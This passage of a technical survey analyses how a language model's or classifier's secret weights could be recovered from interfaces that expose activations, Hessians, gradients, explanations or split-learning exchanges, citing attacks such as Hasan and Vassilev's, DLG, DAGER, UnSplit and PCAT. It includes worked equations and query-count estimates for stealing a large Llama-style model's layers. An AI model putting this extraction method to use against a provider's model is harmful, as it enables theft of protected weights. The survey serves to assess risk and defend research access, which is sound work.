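| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian of the first output | (10, −1) | (−1, 5) |
| Hessian of the second output | (−7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Sum of the two | (3, 6) | (6, 12) |

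The attacker can't identify a neuron from either Hessian alone. But both rows of their sum are multiples of (1, 2), which isolates the first neuron. Subtracting the second Hessian from twice the first isolates the other. A real block has more neurons than inputs and no such simple combinations, so Hasan and Vassilev start from random directions and adjust them until they reproduce all the measured Hessians.

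For a block with *d* inputs, the measurement takes one query at a central point, two for each input and four for each pair of inputs, for a total of 2*d*² + 1, or 8,193 queries at a width of 64. Each query returns all the block's outputs, so the attacker can compute more mixtures of those outputs without further queries, until additional mixtures provide no new information.

The targets were small vision transformers that sort pictures into ten categories, with four blocks, a width of 64 and 128 neurons per block. Hasan and Vassilev measured the alignment between the recovered and true directions as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. They ignored the order and sign of the neurons because the Hessian can reveal neither. The table gives the results for one model with each activation function.

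| Mixtures used | GELU: average alignment | GELU: share above 0.90 | SiLU: average alignment | SiLU: share above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0% | 0.52 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 66% | 0.75 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.94 | 92% |
| 32 | 0.93 | 88% | 0.96 | 95% |

Counting equations shows that at least five mixtures are necessary here, which explains why four failed. With four, the program could still find directions that reproduced the measurements well, but they were wrong, so a good fit doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. With 16 mixtures, the average alignment across three independently trained models per activation function was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU.

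An alignment of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so these directions are far less precise than the results of the ReLU attacks. More precise queries would help only a little. When Hasan and Vassilev gave their program the exact Hessians of one GELU model, the alignment rose from 0.920 to 0.934, so most of the error came from separating the neurons.

To test whether rough directions are useful, they kept the directions fixed and fitted everything else in the block (the size and sign of each neuron's weights, the biases and the second matrix) to another 12,000 queries. They then put the rebuilt block into the original classifier, leaving the other three blocks and everything else unchanged. The classifier gave the same answer as before on 92.8 per cent of test pictures with GELU and 95.0 per cent with SiLU, and its accuracy fell by 1.24 and 0.57 percentage points respectively. None of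 the paper's tables shows how well a block would do if it were fitted to the same answers without fixing the directions, so it is unclear how much the recovered directions contributed.

The number of queries grows with the square of the width. At a width of 4,096, common in models with about 7 billion weights, one block takes 33.6 million queries. At the example model's width of 8,192, one block would take 134 million. Stored at 32 bits per number, the answers to those queries would fill about 4.4 terabytes, about 30 times the size of the whole model. If an interface returned the neuron values before the activation function, the attacker could recover the exact weights of both expanding matrices in all 80 layers from about 8,200 tokens.

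The attack would also need changes to work on the example model. Blocks like those in Llama multiply two weighted sums, so their curvature mixes pairs of directions, and Hasan and Vassilev leave that case for later work. They query the block after the normalisation step because normalisation adds its own curvature. A residual connection has no curvature, so it makes no difference. The readings must be precise enough to show small changes in slope, though an attacker can offset mild rounding or noise by taking larger steps.

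### Extraction assisted by internal readings

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) started from an attack that needs only labels and gave several of its stages access to the target network's internals. They call this assisted extraction. The program reads hidden activations, exact gradients and the gap between the logits. It also reads the true weights, both to keep errors in earlier layers from carrying into later ones and to decide which recovered directions to accept. Their results therefore can't show what activations alone would reveal.

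One comparison indicates how much a single extra number, the gap between the logits, can help the attack. On a network with 256 hidden neurons, the attack found 142 directions when it could read the gap and 24 when it could not. With Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, it found 231 and 88. The searches started from different random points, which may account for some of the difference.

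Finding the directions was not enough to copy the network. On a Leaky ReLU classifier for small pictures of the kind Hasan and Vassilev used, the attack accepted 807 of 832 directions. But the rebuilt classifier matched the target's answer on only 58.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 52.9 per cent for ordinary functional copying. A direction does not include the size or sign of a neuron's weights, or its bias, and the attack did hardly better than guessing on the signs, getting 54 per cent right.

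The opposite happened on an easier task with artificial data, where 139 of 256 directions were enough for 100 per cent agreement. Functional copying without any recovered directions did equally well. In a further test on the artificial tasks, Biswas and colleagues removed the true weights from the stage that determines the signs. The share of correct signs fell from 69 to 46 per cent. The finished copies still agreed with their targets on 99.7 per cent of inputs on average, so high agreement on an easy task is very weak evidence that the weights were recovered.

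Biswas and colleagues use the hidden activations only to sort their measurements by neuron, although the activations also determine each neuron's size, sign and bias, which the directions leave out. An attacker can undo leaky ReLU by dividing the negative values by 0.01, then use least squares to recover all three for every neuron at once. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so 3,073 independent pictures would determine the first layer, and 257 would be enough for each later hidden layer. By comparison, the label-based search used between 705,000 and 12 million queries on each of the smaller artificial-data networks.

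## Gradients as equations about the weights

A weight matrix can leak through gradients in the backward pass as well as through its input and output activations in the forward pass. In a linear model, a single gradient with respect to the input reveals all the weights. For example, if a model computes 3*x* − *y*, raising *x* by 1 always adds 3 to the output, and raising *y* by 1 always subtracts 1. The gradient at every point is therefore (3, −1), which is the list of weights.

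*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from this case and extends it to a simple classifier that turns the weighted sum into a probability *f* with a sigmoid. The gradient is then the weights multiplied by *f*(1 − *f*), so an attacker who sees the prediction *f* can divide by that number to recover the weights. For 784-pixel images, one gradient and one prediction reveal what would otherwise take 784 predictions.

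### Finding the neurons of a small network

With gradients, the attacker no longer has to measure slopes from pairs of nearby queries. In the two-neuron network from the attack on creases, *f*(*x*, *y*) = 4 · ReLU(*x* + 2*y* − 3) + ReLU(−*x* + *y* + 5), only the second neuron is on at (2, 0), and the gradient is (−1, 1). At (4, 0) both are on, and the gradient is (3, 9). The difference, (4, 8), is the first neuron's input weights, (1, 2), multiplied by its output weight, 4.

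Milli and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for networks with one layer of *h* ReLU neurons and no biases. The attacker draws a random line through input space and reads the gradient at both ends and in the middle. The gradient changes only where a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker keeps a half in which it changes and halves the interval again. Once the interval is so short that it almost certainly contains only one such point, subtracting the gradients at its ends gives one neuron's weights. The attacker then searches the rest of the line for the next neuron.

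Like the attack on creases, this one recovers each vector *z* only up to sign. The attacker therefore takes both ReLU(*z* · *x*) and ReLU(−*z* · *x*) as candidates, writes the network as a weighted sum of all 2*h* candidates, and solves for the coefficients using 2*h* ordinary outputs. Candidates that are real neurons get a coefficient of 1 or −1, and the others get 0.

The whole procedure takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries. Milli and colleagues prove that it succeeds with high probability if no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', which means the network can have at most as many neurons as inputs. With *d* inputs, the network has *dh* + *h* weights and each gradient contains *d* numbers, so any method needs at least on the order of *h* gradients. An attacker who receives one output number per query instead of a gradient needs at least on the order of *dh* queries.

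If each search took 30 halvings, a network with 128 neurons would take about 4,000 gradients. Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million ordinary queries on a network of that size. Gradient access reduces the number of queries because the server computes each gradient, which the attacker could otherwise estimate from *d* + 1 ordinary outputs by slightly changing each of the *d* inputs in turn. Milli and colleagues prove that their algorithm also works with gradients estimated this way, but with about *d* times as many queries.

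They left open whether the result extends to deeper networks. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) partly answers this for a special class of networks built from polynomials. Its method recovers one layer at a time, using slopes estimated from ordinary outputs. For each layer, it first finds the space that the weight vectors span and then the individual vectors.

For real image classifiers, Milli and colleagues fell back on functional copying, training a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. Copying a small convolutional network for handwritten digits to 95 per cent accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On colour photographs, the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18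 to copy VGG11.

These savings look smaller when measured in numbers returned. The gradient for a digit image has 784 entries per class, so ten gradient queries return at least 7,840 numbers, while a thousand predictions with ten class probabilities each return 10,000. Gradients let an attacker collect about the same amount of information in far fewer requests, which matters if the provider charges per request or limits the number of requests.

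### Solving for a transformer's matrices

When the server computes the gradient at a token's embedding, it also gives an attacker the exact slope there from a single input. Ordinary queries to a language model can't provide this because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, which was the first reason the ReLU attacks fail on these models.

The easiest matrix to read is the output layer. Each logit is the dot product of one row of *W* with the final hidden state, so its gradient with respect to that state is the row itself. In the four-token model, the third token's logit is 2*a* + *b* for a hidden state (*a*, *b*), and the gradient is (2, 1) for every prompt. A user of the example model could request the gradient of all 128,256 logits for a single prompt and obtain the whole output layer in the developer's own coordinates, with no unknown matrix or rotation left over. (This assumes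 that the interface takes the gradient after the final normalisation.)

An interface might return only the gradient of the loss, where the loss is the negative logprob of a chosen target token. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), an interpretability paper, derives this gradient with respect to the final hidden state. It is the average of all rows of *W*, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, minus the target token's row. If the attacker keeps the prompt and changes the target, only the subtracted row changes, so the two gradients differ by the difference between two rows of *W*. For the first and second tokens of the four-token model, this is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), whatever the probabilities are.

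The attacker therefore obtains every row minus the same unknown vector. Subtracting that vector shifts all the logits of an answer by the same amount, which does not affect the softmax output, so the recovered layer gives the correct probabilities.

Deeper in the model, the attacker can use the gradients on either side of a matrix. Suppose a matrix with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 4) turns *x* into *y*:

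*y*₁ = 3*x*₁ − *x*₂

*y*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂

Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the rates at which the loss changes with *y*₁ and *y*₂. Raising *x*₁ slightly raises *y*₁ three times as much and *y*₂ twice as much, so the loss changes with *x*₁ at the rate 3*g*₁ + 2*g*₂. For *x*₂ the rate is −*g*₁ + 4*g*₂. These are the columns of the matrix, and the general rule is:

gradient at *x* = *W*ᵀ (gradient at *y*)

An attacker who doesn't know *W* calls its rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*). For one loss, the interface returns (1, 1) at *y* and (5, 3) at *x*. For another, it returns (1, −1) at *y* and (1, −5) at *x*. This gives four equations:

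*a* + *c* = 5 and *a* − *c* = 1

*b* + *d* = 3 and *b* − *d* = −5

The solution is *a* = 3, *c* = 2, *b* = −1 and *d* = 4. As with activations, the attacker can use least squares for large matrices and rounded numbers, and needs more readings if the gradients are unevenly spread.

Activations require one independent reading for each input of a matrix, whereas gradients require one for each output. There is a complication when several matrices read the same vector, because the gradient at that vector is the sum of what comes back through all of them. The attacker then has to solve for them together. These are the minimum numbers for one layer of the example model and for its output layer, calculated from the model's dimensions:

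| Matrices | Readings of activations | Readings of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 8,192 | 10,240 |
| Fourth attention matrix | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Both matrices that expand the vector | 8,192 | 57,344 |
| Matrix back to the hidden width | 28,672 | 8,192 |
| Output layer | 8,192 | 128,256 |

An interface that returned both activations and gradients would let the attacker use whichever requires fewer tokens for each matrix. About 8,200 tokens could then be enough for every matrix in the layers, instead of the 28,672 required with activations alone. The attacker can also get many different gradients from the same text by differentiating a different logit each time, whereas reading the same activations again provides no new information.

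Interfaces that return gradients only at the hidden states between layers reveal less about the weights. The gradient before a layer still depends linearly on the gradient after it, but the matrix that connects them describes the whole layer near one input. This matrix mixes attention, normalisation and the feed-forward block, and it changes with the text. The second research function that RAND would allow accepts gradients at the final layer and returns them at the inputs, so its matrix mixes all 80 layers together.

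Gradients would nevertheless speed up Hasan and Vassilev's curvature attack on a single feed-forward block. For each mixture of outputs, an attacker who receives gradients directly needs only one at a central point and one for each input. At a width of 64, with 16 mixtures, that is 1,040 gradients instead of 8,193 queries.

### What a parameter gradient contains

In a parameter gradient, the entry for the weight in row *i* and column *j* of a matrix is *g*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, because that weight multiplies *x*ⱼ and adds the result to *y*ᵢ. For the input (1, 2) and the gradient (1, −1) at the output, the parameter gradient is:

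| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 2 |
| Second row | −1 | −2 |

Each row of this table is a multiple of the layer's input, and each column is a multiple of the gradient at the layer's output, often called the error. A user who receives the table gets no weights directly, but can recover the input activation and the error up to scale. The scale is ambiguous because doubling the input and halving the error gives the same table. If the layer has biases, their gradient is the error itself, which settles the scale.

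At the output layer, the error is the list of all tokens' probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the target's. Each entry of the layer's weight gradient is one entry of this error multiplied by one entry of the final hidden state. The loss gives the target's probability, which sets the scale of both factors. In the example model, one such gradient has 1.05 billion entries, all determined by 128,256 probabilities and 8,192 hidden-state entries. An interface that returned the gradient and the loss would therefore reveal the logprobs and the hidden state, and 8,192 suitable prompts would reveal the layer.

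For an inner matrix, the attacker also needs *y*, which that matrix's gradient doesn't contain. In a simple network, the gradient of the next matrix reveals that matrix's input, and undoing the activation function gives *y*. The gated block of the example model is harder but still tractable on paper. For each neuron, the parameter gradients contain the neuron's final value and the errors at its two weighted sums. These three numbers depend on three unknowns, the two sums and the error at the final value. If the scales are known, the attacker can solve for each neuron separately and get at most two candidate answers. Making this algebra work on rounded gradients from a real model would be much harder.

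One token's parameter gradient is as large as the example model, but it is computed from only about 11 million input and error values. By the equation count, recovering the weights therefore takes the gradients of at least 6,300 tokens.

The gradient for a longer text is the sum of the products for all its tokens. Katz and colleagues prove that the rank of this sum is at most the number of tokens. From the sum alone, the attacker can find the space that the input vectors span but not the individual vectors, much as logits left a matrix *G* unknown. An attacker who chooses the text can avoid this by sending one token at a time. However, a single token's attention proportion on itself is always 1, so the query and key matrices have no effect and their gradients are zero. Recovering those matrices therefore requires prompts of at least two tokens.

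### Experiments that recover data from gradients

Much of the literature on gradient leakage comes from federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each party computes a parameter gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which updates the shared weights. The attacker in this setting already has the model and tries to recover the private data.

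Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that sharing only gradients does not keep the training data secret. Their attacker starts with random noise in place of the training example, runs it through the known model, and adjusts it until the resulting gradient matches the one received. The attack recovered photographs almost pixel for pixel. In a test on BERT, an early language model, it turned random words into nearly complete sentences within 30 steps. Rounding the gradients to 16 bits did not stop the attack.

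Later attacks recover text exactly. *DAGER* (2024) describes one that uses the low rank of the gradient. If the number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the model's width, the gradient of the first query matrix reveals the space that the tokens' embeddings span. The attacker, who must know the embedding matrix, checks which tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings in that space, then uses the second layer to put them in order. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts from models including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. *SOMP* (2026) also reconstructs several texts from their summed gradient, using the separate attention heads to narrow down the candidates.

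*Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) proves that one gradient can identify a whole batch of examples if the network is wide enough. In the paper's main construction, a malicious server chooses the weights to make the data easy to recover.

These attacks all assume the attacker already knows the weights and wants to recover the input. This is much easier than recovering the weights because there are far more equations per unknown. A text of 100 tokens enters the example model as 819,200 numbers, and its parameter gradient has 70.55 billion entries, which gives about 86,000 equations for each unknown. An attacker trying to recover the weights has one unknown for each gradient entry, and most of those entries are redundant.

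Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, write two equations for each layer. In the first, the weights times the input, plus the biases, equal the output, and in the second, the error times the input equals the parameter gradient. They know the weights and solve for the input, whereas a user of a research interface knows the text, can read the inputs from the gradients, and so can use the same equations to solve for the weights. Attacks that recover training data are also evidence that real gradients are precise enough to recover the vectors inside a model, which is the first step in that calculation.

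The same issue arises when two parties each train half of a network and exchange gradients. A fine-tuned adapter, by contrast, retains only the combined effect of many gradients.

### Saliency maps and attribution scores

Companies that explain their models' decisions may return gradients without thinking of them as gradients. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly the output depends on it, and the simplest kind is the input gradient. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, points out that researchers often call such a service "black-box" because its weights are hidden, although a gradient reveals far more than a label.

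Some ways of processing gradients before returning them hardly protect the weights. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy versions of an image to produce a cleaner saliency map. Milli and colleagues needed practically the same number of queries to copy a model with SmoothGrad as with raw gradients. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so averaging doesn't change it.

Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common explanation, also hides little. For the model 3*x* − *y* at the point (2, 5), it gives (6, −5), and the attacker recovers (3, −1) by dividing by the known input. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the prediction. In a linear model, that share is the feature's weight times its distance from its average value. Even if the average is secret, it cancels when the attacker subtracts one input's scores from another's.

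For deep networks, the evidence concerns functional copying. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attacker who has no suitable images and trains a second network to generate images on which the copy and the target disagree. Training that network requires knowing how the disagreement changes with each pixel, which depends on the target's input gradient. Earlier attacks estimated this from extra queries. With exact gradients, the copy of a photograph classifier reached 92.3 per cent accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with 80.6 per cent without them. Miura and colleagues restarted runs that failed to learn, so a real attacker might need more queries. Oksuz and colleagues note that processed gradients also helped this attack on two simpler image sets, but less reliably on the photographs.

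Explanations that report only which features matter most reveal much less. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CUTPURSE* on classifiers for tabular data, such as decision trees. A published attack chooses which features to vary in its next query using rankings from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model around each input. Across six datasets and five types of model, choosing features by rank was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

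LIME also returns the edges of the ranges into which it sorts each feature, and using these raised the attack's agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges are quartiles of the background data, so they contain no information about the model, and an attacker with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues built an attack that uses no explanations, and on data with continuous features it agreed with its targets 7 percentage points more often than the published attack did. They limit their conclusion to the default settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular classifiers.

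Explanations of a language model's output often give one score per input token. A common method multiplies the gradient at each token's embedding by the embedding and adds up the products, which reduces 8,192 numbers to one. At 16 bits per score, the example model would have to return at least 70.6 billion scores before they could contain its weights, compared with 8.6 million full per-token gradients.

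## Split learning as evidence from shared activations and gradients

In split learning, two parties train one network. Each holds some of the layers, and they exchange activations and gradients at the point where the network is split. The method suits organisations such as hospitals, which can't share patient data and may lack the computers to train a large network alone. *Oops!… They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, lists keeping each party's model confidential among the method's claimed benefits. Several experiments have tested that claim, mostly on small image classifiers.

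### One round of training

In the simplest version of split learning, the client has the data and the first few layers of the model, and the server has the rest. The client runs its layers on a batch of examples and sends the activations and labels to the server. The server runs its layers, computes the loss, backpropagates through them and updates its weights. It then returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which the client uses to update its own layers.

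Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that a client that sends labels is sending its text, because in a language model the label for each token is the next token. The U-shaped version of split learning avoids sending labels by giving the client the last layers as well as the first. The server sends its output to the client, which runs the last layers, computes the loss and sends back a gradient. The server passes this gradient back through its own layers and returns the result to the client's first layers.

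If the client held only the embedding and the output layer of the example model, it would send vectors into the server's first layer and read the output of the server's last layer. It would then send gradients into the last layer and receive gradients from the first. These two exchanges are nearly the same as the two fine-tuning functions that RAND would let trusted researchers use, so attacks on split learning are also evidence about that kind of interface.

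Most research studies a server that reconstructs the client's data, but each party can also try to copy the other's layers. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes model theft by functional copying in both directions. A developer with secret weights is in the server's position, so the client's attack is more relevant here.

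### A client that copies the server's layers

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) tested this attack in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*. In split federated learning, several clients train their own copies of the early layers and regularly average them, while the server keeps the later layers. Ordinary federated learning instead gives every client the whole model, so anyone who joins can take it.

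The attacker is one of the clients. It knows the early layers exactly and the architecture of the server's layers, but not their weights. It can send any input with any label, and it receives only the gradient at the cut, without predictions. A single linear layer would leak from one gradient, but Li and colleagues considered deeper networks too hard to recover this way and turned to functional copying. In all five of their methods, the attacker keeps the early layers and trains new layers on top of them. The methods differ in what the new layers learn from:

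- Crafted images. The attacker starts with random noise, picks a label and uses the gradients to adjust the noise until the model's loss for that label is low. The results become training images.
- An image generator. The attacker trains a second network to produce such images.
- Gradient matching. The attacker takes images similar to the real training data, requests gradients for different labels and trains the new layers to produce the same gradients.
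- Plain training. The attacker has some of the real training images and trains on them without using any gradients.
- Soft labels. The attacker does the same but also uses the gradients for wrong labels to estimate how plausible each wrong label is.

The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier that sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories with 91.89 per cent accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the copies when the server's weights stayed fixed and the attacker could request 100,000 gradients. The baseline is a whole network trained from scratch on the attacker's 1,000 real images.

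| Method | Attacker's images | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted images | Noise | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| Image generator | Noise | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Gradient matching | Similar photographs | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| Plain training | 1,000 real ones | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Soft labels | 1,000 real ones | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |
| Baseline | 1,000 real ones | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

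With two server layers, every method produced a copy as accurate as the original. The gradient-matching copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.9 per cent of test images. With eight server layers, the methods that had no real training images did worse than the baseline, and gradient matching scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Plain training did as well as the best gradient methods when the server had two layers, and with more server layers it did much better than the gradient methods that used no real images. The paper's abstract reports over 90 per cent accuracy with five server layers, but only the two methods that used real training images achieved this, and one of them uses no gradients. Most of their success came from the early layers, which the protocol gives to every client. The same 1,000 images gave 90.8 per cent accuracy with those layers and 49.6 per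 cent without them.

Gradients were much less useful while the server was still training its layers, because the same input gave different gradients on each pass through the data. Li and colleagues started these attacks at pass 160 of 200, when the model had begun to converge. With five server layers, the crafted-image attack still fell to 35.6 per cent, the generator attack to 40.0 and gradient matching to 12.1. The paper's text gives about 86 per cent for five layers, but its table lists that figure for two. The attacks also lowered the real model's accuracy by two to three percentage points, because the server was learning from the attacker's noise.

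Plain training still reached 89.9 per cent with five server layers and 78.6 per cent with eight. But each client in this test had 5,000 real images, which raised the baseline to 72.6 per cent, so the shared early layers added only six points with eight server layers.

The number of server layers needed to stop an attack depended on the task and the architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, gradient matching copied two server layers of VGG-11 almost perfectly but did no better than guessing with five. On MobileNetV2, another image classifier, it reached 91.9 per cent accuracy with five server blocks, close to the original's 93.8. Gradient matching also needed the right architecture. With five server layers of VGG-11 and 10,000 gradients, its accuracy fell from 66 per cent to 18 or less when the copy's design differed slightly from the original's, while the accuracy of copies made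 by plain training hardly changed.

Keeping more layers on the server makes the model harder to copy but exposes the client's data, because the client runs fewer layers and the server can reconstruct the client's images more accurately from the activations. Li and colleagues also tried penalising large weights in the client's layers to make them less useful to an attacker. With five server layers, the strongest penalty lowered the accuracy of the plain-training copy by 13.8 percentage points, but it also lowered the real model's accuracy by 6.7 points.

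### Calculating the hidden predictions

Li and colleagues had the server withhold its predictions because earlier attacks that used predictions copied the model well even when many of its layers were on the server. But a client can calculate the predictions from the gradients if the model stays fixed and each gradient comes from a single input.

Each label gives a different error at the output (the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted for that label). If the client averages these errors over all labels, weighting each one by its probability, the result is zero. The gradient at the cut depends linearly on the error, so the same weighted average of the gradients is also zero:

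*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*g*ₙ = 0

Suppose there are three categories, and the same image gives the gradients (−0.5, 0.3), (0.5, −0.7) and (0.5, 0.3) for the three labels. The client then has three equations, the last of which says that probabilities add up to one:

−0.5*p*₁ + 0.5*p*₂ + 0.5*p*₃ = 0

0.3*p*₁ − 0.7*p*₂ + 0.3*p*₃ = 0

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ = 1

The only solution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the withheld predictions. With ten categories, 100,000 gradients would give 10,000 complete sets of probabilities. None of the five methods recovers probabilities this way, so their failure with eight server layers may be due more to the methods than to how much the gradients reveal.

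The calculation fails if the number of categories exceeds the number of entries in the gradient by more than one, because many sets of probabilities then satisfy the equations. It would fail for the example model, which has 128,256 possible next tokens and returns 8,192 numbers at a cut. In U-shaped training, the client doesn't need this calculation because it computes the predictions itself.

### A server that copies the client's layers

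*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) studies the reverse case, in which the server tries to steal the client's layers. The server knows the architecture of those layers but has no data of its own and can't choose the inputs. It sees only the activations, not the inputs or weights that produced them. If a layer multiplied one input by one weight and returned 12, the server could not tell 3 × 4 from 2 × 6.

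The attack searches for the client's input image and weights together. It starts with a guessed image and a random copy of the client's layers, then alternates between adjusting the image and adjusting the copy's weights to bring the copy's output closer to the real activations. A penalty on noisy images favours realistic ones. The table shows how accurately the network classified new images when the copied layers replaced the client's.

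| Client layers | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98% | 88% | 71% |
| 1 copied | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 copied | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 copied | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 6 copied | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, dropped the assumption that the server knows the client's architecture and instead gave the server a small set of labelled examples for the same task, about 0.1 to 5 per cent as many as the client had. The server attaches new early layers to its own later layers and trains only the new ones on these examples.

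The attack trains the new layers without using the client's activations. The server's layers have learned from the client's data and classify correctly only if they receive activations like those the client's layers produce, so training pushes the new layers towards producing similar activations. The attack works better if the server trains the new layers alongside the client, because they can then adjust to the server's layers at each stage of learning.

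| Task | Server's examples per category | Server's examples only | Copy made after training | Copy made during training | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 63.4% | 91.7% | 96.9% | about 99% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 74.2% | 85.6% | 89.5% | about 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 10 | 13.6% | 69.8% | 73.5% | about 80% |

The client held two blocks of layers in each of these tests. In a separate test on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the copy's accuracy fell from 79.0 per cent when the client held one block to 68.6 per cent when it held four. Adding noise to the activations did not protect the client's layers, as expected, because the attack does not use the activations.

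Gao and Zhang report that PCAT clearly outperforms UnSplit, but PCAT has real examples to work with, which UnSplit lacks. Their comparison also counts layers differently, so the "two layers" on which UnSplit reached only 63.3 per cent for handwritten digits are the six layers in the earlier table. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) criticises UnSplit for needing the client's architecture and working only on simple networks or datasets, and PCAT for depending on some of the private data.

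PCAT and plain training both succeed mainly because the attacker already holds part of the trained network and has suitable examples. Neither attack needs the values the other party sends during training, except that PCAT uses server layers that learned from them. Adding noise to these values or rounding them at the cut would therefore do little to stop either attack.

### Language models leak the client's text

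Research on split language models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured how much of the client's text leaks. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), the server has the weights of the client's layers and receives the activations for a prompt. It adjusts guessed embeddings until they produce the same activations, then converts the embeddings into tokens.

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much gradients add to such an attack. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its 12 layers. The attacker had the public weights of the first six layers, but the client had trained its copy further. Using 32 public documents, the attacker learns a linear map from activations to token embeddings. For each position in a private document, it uses the map to list likely tokens, runs them through its copy of the layers and keeps those whose activations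 best match the real ones. The gradient at each position depends on the next token, so an attacker who also sees gradients can use them to suggest half of the candidates.

Activations alone revealed 94.2 per cent of tokens, and adding gradients raised this to 97.4 per cent. The share of 32-token documents with every token correct rose much more, from 13.7 to 37.8 per cent, because a single wrong token excludes a document from that share.

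Gradients can also undo a defence. In an earlier case study by the same researchers, *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026), the client mixed 32 real vectors with 48 decoys in each message to the server. The loss excluded the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could identify the real vectors in every message. It still recovered very little text, about one more token in a hundred than it would have by always guessing the most common token.

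None of these studies measures how much of the provider's layers a client could steal, and no one appears to have published such a measurement for a language model. Liu and colleagues mention that UnSplit and PCAT copy a client's layers, but they describe no class of attack in which a client copies the server's layers. Their classes cover data leaks, poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

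The text attacks are weak evidence about such theft because they start from known weights and recover the data, as the attacks on federated learning do.

### From eleven layers to eighty

Suppose a provider offered U-shaped fine-tuning of the example model and gave the customer the embedding, the first two layers and the output layer. The customer would receive 3.8 billion weights, about 5 per cent of the model, without any attack, and the other 66.7 billion would stay on the server.

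For every token, the customer would also receive 8,192 activations after the server's layers and 8,192 gradient entries at the first cut. At that rate, about 4.1 million tokens could supply as many equations as there are secret weights, and a fine-tuning job can easily use that many. But each equation would involve 78 layers at once, and nobody has shown how to solve such a system. The gradient methods of Li and colleagues failed with only eight layers of a small classifier, though they might have done better with the calculated predictions.

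Plain training is also unlikely to work as well on a language model. It succeeded with 1,000 images because the task had only ten categories and the shared early layers had already learned much of it. Two early layers of the example model would cover much less of its task, and a few thousand examples are far too few to reproduce what the missing 78 layers learned. PCAT's success is even less relevant to a dishonest customer, because its attacker held most of the network and had to replace only a small part.

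The three studies that copied the other party's layers show only that a client or server can make a functional copy of a few missing layers. None of them measured how close the copied weights were to the real ones.

A customer would have a much better chance of recovering the provider's weights if the provider kept only a few consecutive layers secret. Politis and Pappas tested a setup in which the server trains two, four or six consecutive layers and the client has the rest, although they were trying to protect the client. If the provider's secret weights were in those server layers, the customer could read activations and gradients on both sides of them. If the server held only a single feed-forward block, the customer could query it directly, as Hasan and Vassilev did. The number of secret layers between the points where a customer can read or insert vectors therefore matters more than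 the size of the whole model.

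## Fine-tuning services and what adapters and loss values reveal

In split learning the customer runs part of the network, whereas with a fine-tuning service the provider does all the training and the customer only uploads examples of the behaviour they want. Some providers keep the tuned model on their servers and answer prompts with it, so the customer receives the same kind of output as from any other API. A provider may also report the loss during training, which helps the customer judge whether the model is improving. Some services also let the customer download the trained adapter.

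### What OpenAI, Google and Tinker return

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service for closed models such as GPT-4.1 nano. When a job finishes, the customer gets a model ID for API requests, and the weights stay with OpenAI. OpenAI saves a version of the model after each pass through the training data and reports that version's loss on the customer's validation examples. A copy of OpenAI's software documentation on the website Tessl also lists the training loss.

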